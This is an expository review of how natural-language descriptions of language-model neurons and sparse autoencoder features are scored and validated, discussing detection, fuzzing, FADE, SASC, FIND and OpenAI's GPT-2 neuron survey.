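Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that predicting exact activations is the wrong task for sparse autoencoder features. Such a feature is inactive on more than 99.99 per cent of passages, so most of the variation is in whether it activates at all. A description should therefore work as a classifier, separating activating passages from the rest.

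The simplest test from EleutherAI, where this work began, is the *detection score*. A language model reads the description and a set of passages and judges which passages activate the feature. It gives one short answer per passage instead of a number for every token, so the same budget covers many more passages. EleutherAI used five activating examples from different levels of the activation distribution and 20 random non-activating examples. Including weaker activations improves on using only the top ones, because a description that fits only the strongest responses will fail on some of the others.

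Detection does not require the model to locate the activating token, so a description can score well by naming the right kind of passage. Paulo and colleagues pair it with *fuzzing*, in which the model judges whether the marked tokens in each passage are the activating ones. A description such as "the word stop" can score well on fuzzing because it identifies the token, but badly on detection because it omits the context. Comparing the two scores shows whether a description has the token right, the context right, or both.

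Two further proposed tests replace the model's explicit judgement. One checks whether the description makes activating passages more predictable to a language model than a fixed dummy description does. The other converts the description and the passages into vectors and checks whether activating passages lie closer to the description than non-activating passages do. This second test is the fastest scoring method, since an embedding model with 400 million parameters is enough.

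These tests only partly solve the problem of rare errors. If 0.1 per cent of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of 20 random passages contains it is about 2 per cent. That is four times the chance with five passages but still very low, so near-misses would be useful here too.

Precision also depends on the proportion of activating passages in the sample. Suppose a description correctly fits every active passage and wrongly fits 1 per cent of inactive ones. In a sample of five active and 20 inactive passages, it will usually fit none of the inactive ones, which gives a precision of 100 per cent. But if the feature is active on one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text, the description will fit about 100 inactive passages for every active one, and its precision on that text will be about 1 per cent.

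### Two sanity checks for scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings most of these methods into one framework, in which every test compares two lists of numbers over the same inputs. One list gives the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the described concept is present in it. Methods differ in the formula that compares the lists, in the source of the concept labels (people, a labelled dataset, a model's judgement or the prompt that generated the text), in whether they compare whole inputs or single tokens, and in which inputs they use. The paper covers 19 earlier methods and tests 18 formulas.

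The first example uses an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares four descriptions of the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
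| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a module responds to all pets and nothing else, the description "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" get the same perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect intersection over union (IoU).

Two general checks follow from this example, and both damage the correct labels for a unit. The *Missing Labels Test* removes each positive label with a probability of one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The *Extra Labels Test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable formula should score the damaged labels lower than the correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues count a formula as passing a test if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90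 per cent of units.

The checks used both real units and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The real units came from eight settings, including hidden and output neurons of image and language models. The table shows the percentage of real units for which the score fell. The last column also accounts for the simulated neurons.

| Formula | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
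| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | fails |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | fails |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | fails |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7 | 99.8 | passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | passes |

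AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting a concept as present varies. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Oikarinen and colleagues classify SASC's explanation score as a variant of this measure. The mean activation difference fails when labels are removed, which agrees with the dog example, where "beagles" scored as well as "dogs". The correlation on top and random inputs corresponds to OpenAI's simulation score. It does worst on descriptions that are too broad, as the calculation about "2001" would predict.

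### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures occur because the concept is present in very few inputs. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts are about dogs, and a neuron returns 1 on those and 0 on the rest. With correct labels, the mean activation difference is 1. If half the dog labels are removed, the 50 texts that are still labelled have a mean activation of 1. The other 50 now count as texts without the concept, but they raise the mean of that group of 99,950 to only 0.0005. The difference falls from 1 to 0.9995, which is too little to notice. If the concept were present in half of all texts, removing half the labels would reduce the difference to 0.67.

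Adding 100 wrong labels has a much larger effect, because they make up half of the small group of labelled texts. The average activation in that group falls to 0.5, and the mean activation difference falls with it.

The formulas that pass measure errors relative to the number of inputs that contain the concept or activate the neuron, not to the whole corpus. In this example, either removing half of the labels or doubling their number lowers the F1 score from 1 to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71. These values hardly change if the concept becomes ten times rarer.

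Because real mistakes may not resemble random changes to labels, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on an image model with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They replaced a concept with its largest subcategory or its smallest supercategory, and nearly every formula passed or failed as it had with random changes. They also argue that the two checks cover the most common real failures. For example, a description is too narrow if it gives only one theme of a polysemantic neuron, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds.

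The checks are easier to pass than real cases in one respect. Random removal affects strong and weak activations equally, so about half of the top inputs lose their labels, and a correlation on top and random inputs reflects this. But a real second theme may produce only moderate activations. The top inputs would then include none of it, and the random inputs probably wouldn't either if it is also rare. OpenAI's sample of passages can therefore miss a second theme as well as excessive breadth.

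Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement for a formula. To rank the formulas, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct concept is known, mostly output neurons, and measured how consistently each formula scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over uniformly sampled inputs reached 0.88, the F1 score 0.81, the mean activation difference 0.70, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but adding a constant to every activation made it almost useless, even though this doesn't change what the neuron responds to. The ranking is less certain than the two checks because output neurons may behave differently from hidden ones.

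### The test text matters as well as the formula

Replacing the mean difference in SASC with the F1 score would change very little. For the description "beagles", ten of SASC's test phrases fit the description and activate the dog module, and ten do neither, so the F1 score and the correlation on these 20 phrases are both 1. No score can show that the description leaves out poodles if none of the test phrases mention poodles.

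Oikarinen and colleagues point out that methods comparing generated examples with an ordinary dataset count everything in the dataset as lacking the concept, although some of it will contain the concept by chance. Because the labels are incomplete, a formula that is insensitive to missing labels is a sensible choice, but the test then can't detect a description that is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two sources of text. Generated text works well for measuring precision because it supplies plenty of examples of even a rare concept. Recall requires natural text that activates the unit, which people or a language model then compare with the description. The two results can be combined into one F1 score, as in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on inputs that weren't used to write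 it. SASC does this by testing on newly written phrases instead of the original n-grams, but it also uses those phrases to choose the best of five candidates, which partly undoes the benefit.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, keep the measurements separate, so that the pattern of scores indicates what is wrong with a description. Three of their four measures concern what activates a feature:

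- *Clarity* compares activations on text written from the description with activations on random natural text. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.
- *Responsiveness* uses natural passages from both high and lower activation levels. A language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the formula for clarity is then applied without the partial cases.
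- *Purity* uses the same ratings, ranks the passages by activation and measures how far the top of the ranking consists of passages with the concept.

The fourth measure, *faithfulness*, concerns how changing the feature's activation affects the model's output. To measure clarity, Puri and colleagues take the comparison text from a natural dataset because a language model told to avoid a concept may produce text biased toward that concept. SASC's request for phrases "not similar" to the description carries the same risk.

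Purity corresponds to recall as defined above, although its formula is called average precision. The names are reversed because some researchers treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, while others treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. For the dog module, "beagles" would have a clarity near 1 but a low purity, because most of the strongly activating passages are about other dogs. A polysemantic feature whose description covers only one theme also has high clarity and low purity, and Puri and colleagues give a real example.

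The scores show the opposite pattern for a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating passages do contain the word. Clarity is low, presumably because a model writing about belts will mostly write about clothing. Natural text doesn't reveal this error because other uses of "belt" are too rare in the sample, which is the same reason random passages don't reveal the error in "2001".

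Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation scores on 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using descriptions from an earlier project. The 10 per cent of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. The model that wrote those descriptions had been trained on examples with high simulation scores, so it may have learned to write phrases that score well on simulation and neglect other themes.

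Any measure that relies on a language model to rate passages is affected by that model's mistakes. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, their usual rater, with the larger GPT-4o, the two models agreed on 93 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 per cent of those it rated as clearly containing it. The two models agreed on only 45 per cent of partial cases, which is a good reason to leave those cases out. GPT-4o is not an independent standard, so these figures measure the consistency of the ratings rather than their accuracy.

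## Tests on artificial modules with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so a score gives only indirect evidence that a description is right. Researchers who build a module themselves know the correct description and can compare it with the method's output. Singh and colleagues did this with 54 artificial modules as their main evaluation of SASC.

### How the modules work

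Each module has a *keyphrase*, such as "math", "crime" or "hunger". It uses Instructor, an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a text t and a keyphrase k, the module returns

f(t) = −‖e(t) − e(k)‖

where e is the embedding and the bars stand for the Euclidean distance between two embeddings. Suppose "solve the equation" is at a distance of 0.4 from "math" and "parked the car" is at 0.9. The module for "math" then returns −0.4 and −0.9, so the equation ranks higher. The largest possible response is 0, for a text whose embedding is identical to that of the keyphrase.

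The keyphrases summarise 54 existing datasets of short texts. The smallest has 119 texts in favour of environmentalism, and the largest has 10,441 about computer science. To check the modules, Singh and colleagues wrote five phrases related to each keyphrase and confirmed that each module responded more strongly to the phrases for its own keyphrase than to those for other keyphrases.

### Results in three settings

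In the default setting, SASC takes its trigrams from the module's own dataset. In the second setting, it takes them from one of the 54 datasets, chosen at random, which may contain little about the keyphrase. In the third, Singh and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation three times that of the module's responses to every response in the summarising step.

They ran each module three times per setting, for a total of 162 runs, and judged whether each description was essentially equivalent to the keyphrase. They also tested a version that summarises the top n-grams but doesn't use scores to choose among the candidates. The table shows the accuracy of both versions in per cent, with the standard error.

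| Setting | SASC | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.3 ± 3 | 75.3 ± 2 |
| Unrelated corpus | 66.7 ± 4 | 54.0 ± 2 |
| Added noise | 67.9 ± 4 | 45.6 ± 2 |

Scoring adds about 13 percentage points in the first two settings and 22 with noise. If a module's responses follow a normal distribution, the top 0.1 per cent of trigrams are about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean without noise. With noise, the trigrams that reach the top 0.1 per cent have true responses only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the helper model gets a much less relevant list.

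However, the noise affects only the summarising step. SASC still scores the candidates on the module's clean responses, which makes scoring look more useful than it would be for a module that is noisy all the time. If the same noise were added to the responses to the 20 test texts, each explanation score would have a standard error of about 1.3 from the noise alone, and scoring would often select the wrong candidate.

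Scoring also can't help if none of the five candidates is correct. With noise, a single candidate is right about 46 per cent of the time. If the five were independent, at least one would be right in 95 per cent of runs, but SASC succeeds in only 68 per cent. Either the candidates tend to be wrong in the same runs, or scoring often ranks a wrong candidate above a correct one. Singh and colleagues don't report how often a correct candidate was available, so it isn't clear which step needs improving.

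They also measured similarity to the keyphrase with BERT-score, which compares the vectors that a language model produces for the words of two texts. They state that average accuracy and average BERT-score always rise together. This holds for the variations described below, but not for all the results in the three settings. Without scoring, accuracy is higher with the unrelated corpus than with noise (54 against 46 per cent), but BERT-score is slightly lower (0.554 against 0.565).

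### How much help the corpus gives

An artificial module in the default setting is easier to describe than a real one, because the corpus is already about the right subject. The trigrams for the "sports" module come from texts about sports, so a helper model might answer "sports" after reading a random selection of them. Some trigrams probably contain the keyphrase, and these will rank near the top because they are so close to it.

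A control that summarised random trigrams from each dataset would show how much of the 88 per cent depends on the module. Singh and colleagues don't report one, but their noise setting, which presumably uses the same datasets, comes fairly close. The ranking there was mostly noise, yet summarising without scoring still found the keyphrase in 46 per cent of runs. The module's responses clearly add information, since accuracy is 75 per cent without the noise, but a good part of that accuracy seems to come from the subject of the corpus.

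The 67 per cent accuracy with an unrelated corpus is probably a better guide to real use, although the corpus is sometimes partly related. The 54 datasets include four on research in physics, computer science, statistics and mathematics, and another on mathematics and science in general, so a randomly chosen corpus can contain some relevant trigrams. An encyclopedia such as WikiText should fall between the two settings for most subjects.

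### Variations and other methods

Singh and colleagues repeated the default setting with different n-gram lengths, with LLaMA-2 (an open model with 13 billion parameters) in place of GPT-3, and with two older methods.

| Version | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| SASC with trigrams and GPT-3 | 88.3 |
| SASC with bigrams | 81.5 |
| SASC with 4-grams | 88.9 |
| LLaMA-2 writes the descriptions | 87.0 |
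| LLaMA-2 writes the test texts | 85.2 |
| Topic modelling | 11.1 |
| Gradient search | 9.3 |

Trigrams and 4-grams differ by only one run out of 162, so the longer n-grams don't justify their extra computation here. Bigrams do somewhat worse. LLaMA-2 does nearly as well as GPT-3 at both tasks. Among four older OpenAI models, the larger ones generally produced better descriptions, but this comparison used the best of each module's five candidates, so it didn't test whether scoring would have selected that candidate.

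Topic modelling sorts the n-grams into 100 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Singh and colleagues took the five topics that best matched the module's top 30 n-grams and looked for the keyphrase among the five leading words of each. The method had 25 chances to include the keyphrase but still failed in 89 per cent of runs, largely because the topics come from n-grams shared by all modules and few were specific to any one module.

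Gradient search, the method of Poerner and colleagues, did even worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it produces activating text rather than a description. A helper model might have found a theme in several of its outputs, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

Another experiment varied the corpus size by drawing random trigrams from WikiText. BERT-score stopped improving at about 100,000 trigrams, roughly 1 per cent of the total. For subjects as common as sports or health, a researcher could therefore skip 99 per cent of the computation with little loss in BERT-score. This won't work for rare subjects. If one trigram in 100,000 activates a module, a sample of that size contains one such trigram on average, too few to fill the list of 50, while the whole of WikiText contains about 92.

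### Does a high explanation score mean a correct description?

In all three settings, Singh and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the explanation score. This is useful evidence because a researcher studying a real module has no known answer to check against and must rely on the score. The result also indicates that the helper model writes suitable test texts, at least for simple subjects.

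Text written not to fit a description could distort the score if it pushed the module's response unusually low, so they checked it separately. The modules did not generally respond this way. Each responded most strongly to the text written from its own description, and subtracting its response to the unrelated text slightly weakened this pattern.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of module. All 54 modules measure distance in the same embedding space, so their responses probably have similar distributions and a score of 2 means much the same for each. Dictionary features, by contrast, are active so rarely that even a poor description of one can score highly. The artificial modules also respond gradually. A module for "crime" responds fairly strongly to text about police because the two are close in meaning, so a nearly correct description gets a fairly high score. It would not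 for a neuron that responds to only one word.

### Successes and failures

The paper prints six descriptions that Singh and colleagues judged correct and three that they judged incorrect.

| Keyphrase | SASC's description | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| sports | sports | correct |
| crime | crime and criminal activity | correct |
| environmentalism | environmentalism and climate action | correct |
| atheistic | atheism and related topics, such as theism, religious beliefs, and atheists | correct |
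| definition | defining or explaining something | correct |
| facts | information or knowledge | correct |
| derogatory | negative language and criticism | incorrect |
| ungrammatical | language | incorrect |
| subjective | art and expression | incorrect |

The boundary is debatable. "Negative language and criticism" is about as close to "derogatory" as "information or knowledge" is to "facts". The description for "atheistic" includes theism and religious belief, so it would also fit a module for religion.

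All three failures concern the tone or form of a text rather than its subject. By a rough count, 18 of the 54 keyphrases are of this kind, including "sarcasm", "spam" and "opinion". Singh and colleagues don't give separate figures for them, but the average accuracy of 88.3 per cent corresponds to 19 failures in 162 runs. If all 19 were in this group, accuracy would be 65 per cent on tone and form and 100 per cent on subjects. The real difference is probably smaller, but the average doesn't show it.

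Singh and colleagues suggest two causes of failure but don't say which applies to which case. N-grams may not capture the pattern, or the module may not represent its keyphrase properly. Both could apply to the keyphrase "ungrammatical". Three words cut from a correct sentence are often ungrammatical on their own, so trigrams from grammatical and ungrammatical text can look alike.

But the module may also be flawed. It measures how close a text is in meaning to the word "ungrammatical". The phrase "rules of grammar" is close in meaning to that word, although it contains no error. "She go to school" contains an error but is about school. If the module responds to the first and not the second, "language" is a fair description of what it does, and SASC is marked wrong because the module was built incorrectly.

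This would be easy to test by running the module on the 834 ungrammatical texts in its dataset and the 826 grammatical ones in another. If its responses are no higher for the ungrammatical texts, the construction is at fault. The five phrases used to check each module don't test this, because they only had to be related to the keyphrase. The same test would be worthwhile for "sarcasm" and "subjective", since sarcastic text rarely discusses sarcasm.

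### Lenient matching rules

Singh and colleagues judged accuracy by searching each description for certain strings and then having a person correct the errors, which they call relatively rare. Many of the strings are parts of words, such as "defin" and "evacuat", so the search evidently doesn't require whole words. Some of the published rules therefore accept the opposite of the right answer. The rule for "subjective" accepts "bias", which is part of "unbiased", and the rule for positive film reviews accepts "like", which is part of "dislike". A person would probably notice these errors, but might be less likely to reject a description that is merely too vague.

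Several datasets come in pairs that take opposite sides. For example, one contains texts against Hillary Clinton and another contains texts supporting her. Both modules have the keyphrase "Hillary", and either rule accepts any description that includes "Clinton". Since the keyphrase fully determines the module, the two modules compute the same function and differ only in the corpus SASC uses. The keyphrases "environmentalism", "health" and "computers" also occur twice, so the 54 modules include only 50 different functions.

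The experiment therefore can't show whether SASC detects which side a text takes on Clinton or the environment, and it barely tests this for other pairs. The modules for "sexist" and "feminism" are different functions, but the rules for both accept "women". The rules for "pro-life" and "abortion" both accept "abortion". The rules for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" are identical. SASC failed on "ungrammatical", but its answer would have passed the search if the helper model had written "grammar" instead of "language".

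Singh and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on matching rules, using a different embedding model to compare each description with all the correct answers. The right answer was the closest in 44 of 54 cases (81.5 per cent) and among the closest two in 48 (88.9 per cent). The four repeated keyphrases could explain the difference, if the comparison used keyphrases and counted only one of each identical pair as closest. The check suggests that lenient matching didn't greatly inflate the average, but it can't detect a missing stance either, because the keyphrases don't include one.

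### No module has two themes

Every module in this experiment was built to have a correct one-phrase description, but many real neurons have none. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives examples from a small Gemma model. One neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The 88 per cent accuracy on the artificial modules doesn't show how SASC would describe neurons like these.

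A test for this would need only a small change to the formula. For two keyphrases k₁ and k₂, a module could return

f(t) = −min(‖e(t) − e(k₁)‖, ‖e(t) − e(k₂)‖)

so that text close to either one produces a large response. Singh and colleagues don't report such a test.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) does include functions with two themes. Its benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions with known answers, most of which operate on numbers or rearrange the letters of a string. The part closest to SASC's test has 140 functions that respond to one concept, such as "road transport" or "Greek mythology", and 60 that respond to either of two concepts.

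Each of these functions prompts a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is related to the function's concept and 0 otherwise. It then returns p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the two answers. On average, the one-concept functions return 0.85 for words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. But a few are unreliable. The function for "hiking" averages only 0.38 on its own words, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" returns 0.71 for unrelated words.

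### Finding the right inputs

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to describe a function, though they did not test SASC itself. In the first, the model gets a fixed list of ten words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated, with the function's outputs. In the second, it works as an agent that chooses its own words, reads the outputs and tries again. In the third, the agent starts with the fixed list. The table shows the results for functions of one or two concepts, on a test where guessing scores 0.33.

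| Model | Fixed list | Agent | Agent with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Without the list, even GPT-4 did much worse. The agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which produce no response from a function about arachnids or the New York Times. This supports SASC's approach of running a large corpus through the module first, since describing a concept seems easier than finding an input that activates it. However, a corpus may not include related words, whereas the list always included two.

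Unlike SASC, an agent can test near-misses. In one printed example, GPT-4 found that "car" produced 0.98 and then tried other vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" also produced high values, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" produced values near zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. The correct answer was road transport, and "train" had produced only 0.13, so the agent had the evidence for the narrower description but didn't use it.

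### How the benchmark grades a description

Another language model grades each description by choosing which of three words fits it best. One word belongs to the function being described, and the other two belong to other functions. The model does this ten times per function. Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna for this task, and its scores correlated at 0.90 with those of human judges on a sample of functions. They preferred this test because GPT-4, when asked to compare descriptions directly, treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as equivalent.

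The test is still lenient, because a description can pass while missing one of a function's concepts. If a function responds to plants and winter sports, with five of the ten correct words about each, a description that mentions only plants should let the grader get the plant words right and guess on the others, for a score of about 0.67. That is well above chance, and in the printed examples any score above chance counts as a success. Schwettmann and colleagues report that complex functions are usually harder to describe than simple ones, but the averages in the table don't show how often a description named both concepts.

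Some functions in the benchmark have a planted exception. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". The language models almost never found the exceptions, yet their descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than their descriptions of functions without exceptions. Only two of the ten test items fell under the exception, so a description that missed it could still get the other eight right. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more items that fall under the exception when it matters.

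They describe their benchmark as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for interpreting real models. Its concept functions take single words, so it doesn't test whether a method can describe a response that depends on context. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists two ways to plant a known answer inside an actual network. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train an ordinary network so that its internal computation follows a chosen explanation. These networks are closer to real models in structure, but a compiled program usually does something simple and exact, so a method that summarises themes in text may find little to describe.

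## Descriptions of units in real language models

Researchers have only indirect evidence that a description of a unit in a trained language model is right. They score the description, compare it with a human-written one, or check whether it fits what the model uses the unit for. Singh and colleagues did all three with BERT, using the transformer factors Yun and colleagues learned.

### SASC and human readers on BERT

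SASC's descriptions of the 1,500 factors in BERT's 13 layers had an average explanation score of 1.77 standard deviations, with lower scores in deeper layers. The deeper factors may respond to more complicated things, or they may need more context than a trigram provides.

Yun and colleagues had described some of the factors after reading the words that activated each one most. Singh and colleagues computed explanation scores for 31 of these human descriptions. SASC's description scored higher in 19 of the 31 cases (61 per cent). SASC's descriptions averaged 1.6, and the human descriptions averaged 1.0. The table shows eight of the cases, with some of the human wording shortened.

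| Layer, factor | Human description | Score | SASC's description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 13 | numerical values | −0.21 | numbers | −0.08 |
| 0, 30 | "left", adjective or verb, mixed senses | 3.68 | someone or something leaving | 5.87 |
| 4, 30 | "left", verb, leaving or exiting | 4.44 | leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| 4, 47 | plants, noun, vegetation | 6.26 | trees | 5.04 |
| 4, 16 | "park", noun, a common first and last name | −0.03 | names of parks | 1.87 |
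| 10, 386 | war | 0.20 | media, such as television, movies, or video games | −0.15 |
| 4, 2 | "mind", noun, what makes a person aware of the world | 0.77 | concept of thinking, remembering, and having memories | 11.19 |
| 10, 195 | several nouns in a row, as in a list | −0.83 | different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology | 9.83 |

SASC has the higher average only because of the last two rows. Without them, SASC averages about 1.0 and the human descriptions about 1.1. Most scores are low, with a median of 0.47 for SASC and 0.19 for the human descriptions. Only 11 of SASC's descriptions and nine of the human ones reach 1, the cut-off Singh and colleagues used when counting topics.

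If the factor is inactive on most text, a few test phrases that happen to contain "mind" could produce a score of 11.19, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that the description is exceptionally good. The score of 9.83 may be due to the form of the test phrases rather than their topic. According to the human label, this factor responds to lists of nouns, and SASC's description is itself a list of nouns. If the helper model imitated that form and wrote phrases like "painting, sculpture and dance", the factor would respond to the lists, whatever they were about.

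Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A person and SASC both described factor 13 at layer 4 as responding to numbers, yet their descriptions score below zero. Yun and colleagues labelled the same factor "close parentheses" at layer 6 and "unit exchange with parentheses" at layer 10. The factor may therefore respond to numbers in a particular setting, such as "5 km (3 mi)", and a model asked to write phrases about numbers is unlikely to produce that setting. If so, "numbers" is a reasonable description but too broad.

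"Leaving or being left" probably scores only 0.90 because a phrase can describe leaving without containing the word "left". If the factor responds to the word, a phrase like "she walked out" won't activate it. The human description names the word, so more of its test phrases will have contained it. But at layer 0, SASC's "someone or something leaving" scored 5.87 without naming the word. Each description has only ten fitting phrases, so its score can depend heavily on how many of them include "left".

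The comparison also favours SASC because Singh and colleagues used the same score to pick its phrase from five candidates and to compare that phrase with the human one. That selection alone can add roughly 0.5 to SASC's score. Subtracting 0.5 from every SASC score would reverse five of its 19 wins and leave it ahead in 14 of the 31 cases (45 per cent). The actual bias is probably smaller than 0.5 wherever one candidate was clearly better than the rest.

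The human descriptions were also at a disadvantage because Yun and colleagues wrote them as notes for readers, not as prompts. A language model given the note that "park" is a common first and last name might well list people's names. A fair comparison would need new test texts, to remove the advantage of selection, and reworded notes. The result supports the modest conclusion that SASC's descriptions score about as well as these notes and take no human labour.

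### Whether descriptions fit the task

Singh and colleagues also checked whether factors that are useful for a task have descriptions relevant to that task. They converted each text in a classification dataset into 19,500 numbers, one for each factor at each layer, and fitted a sparse logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses only a few of its inputs. They then judged whether the descriptions of the 25 factors with the largest coefficients were relevant to the task. The figures are percentages, averaged over three fits.

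| Dataset | Task | Classifier accuracy | Relevant among top 10 | Relevant among top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | sort headlines into world, sports, business or science and technology | 81 | 100 | 96 |
| SST2 | tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 84 | 80 | 44 |
| Emotion | identify which of six emotions a tweet expresses | 75 | 50 | 35 |

For film reviews, about eight of the ten factors that mattered most to the classifier had relevant descriptions, compared with about three of the next 15. The most important factors therefore tend to have the most sensible descriptions, which is some evidence that the descriptions are right.

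The 96 per cent for AG News is less impressive than it looks, because news covers so much that a description of almost any subject can count as relevant. Singh and colleagues print one fit in full. Ten of its 25 entries are the same factor at different layers, and SASC described most of them as sports teams. Six other descriptions, including "such", "activity or process" and "end with the word until", have no obvious connection with the four categories. An average of 96 per cent allows only three irrelevant descriptions across all three fits, so at least three of these six must have counted as relevant. A control with randomly chosen factors would show how often a description counts as relevant by chance.

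In the printed fit for emotion, the factor with the largest coefficient is described as "types of road interchanges". Either the description misses what the factor contributes, or the classifier has picked up a coincidence in the tweets. The factor described as "end in oss or osses" looks equally irrelevant, but it could well help to identify sadness if it responds to "loss". Readers can therefore wrongly judge a factor to be relevant or irrelevant.

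### OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's 2023 survey was much larger, covering every neuron of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure. OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through the model and took the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts as lists of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron's activations from this description to produce the simulation score.

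Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300, and considered most of them uninteresting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in deeper layers, as SASC's were on BERT, and also lower in larger models.

The poor descriptions are partly due to GPT-4, because people wrote better ones for the same kind of neuron. The score doesn't seem to be the main problem, since people also tended to prefer the descriptions that scored well. Larger models wrote better descriptions than smaller ones, and GPT-4's descriptions improved when it could revise them. To revise a description, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, OpenAI ran them through the network, and GPT-4 rewrote the description based on the activations. The counterexamples give GPT-4 some of the near-misses that SASC's prompt lacks.

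The low scores are also partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI tried replacing them with other directions in the same layer. It started from a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe the direction and adjusting the direction to raise its correlation with the simulated activations. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons. Some directions in the layer can therefore be described clearly. But the procedure searches for directions that suit a description, so the high score is not evidence that the network uses them.

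*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found that even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The published activation values also differ from those of standard GPT-2. In August 2023, OpenAI added a note to its code repository explaining that it had run its GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the function that computes each neuron's output, instead of the original version. The models behave almost identically with either version.

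### Which passages to show the describing model

The next large surveys described the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline for describing these features and tested its settings one at a time, mostly on a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Their describing model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage.

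The passages come from ten million tokens of web text, which the researchers ran through Gemma in pieces of 256 tokens. About 15 per cent of the features in a typical layer never activated, and 30 per cent activated no more than 200 times. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5 per cent never activated. Some features evidently need a long passage to activate, so ranking trigrams, as SASC does, would not be useful for them.

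The most important setting is which activating passages the model is given. Paulo and colleagues compared the passages with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, and equal numbers from each level of activation. They tested every description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 passages that don't activate the feature. The table shows median scores, where guessing would score about 0.5.

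| Passages shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Including weaker activations when writing descriptions improves fuzzing and detection scores, but the gain is small compared with the differences between features. With the strongest activations alone, the middle half of the features score between 0.64 and 0.83 on fuzzing. Descriptions written from the strongest activations are better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature (higher precision) but worse at recognising passages that activate it weakly (lower recall). A test on only the strongest passages would not detect the lower recall.

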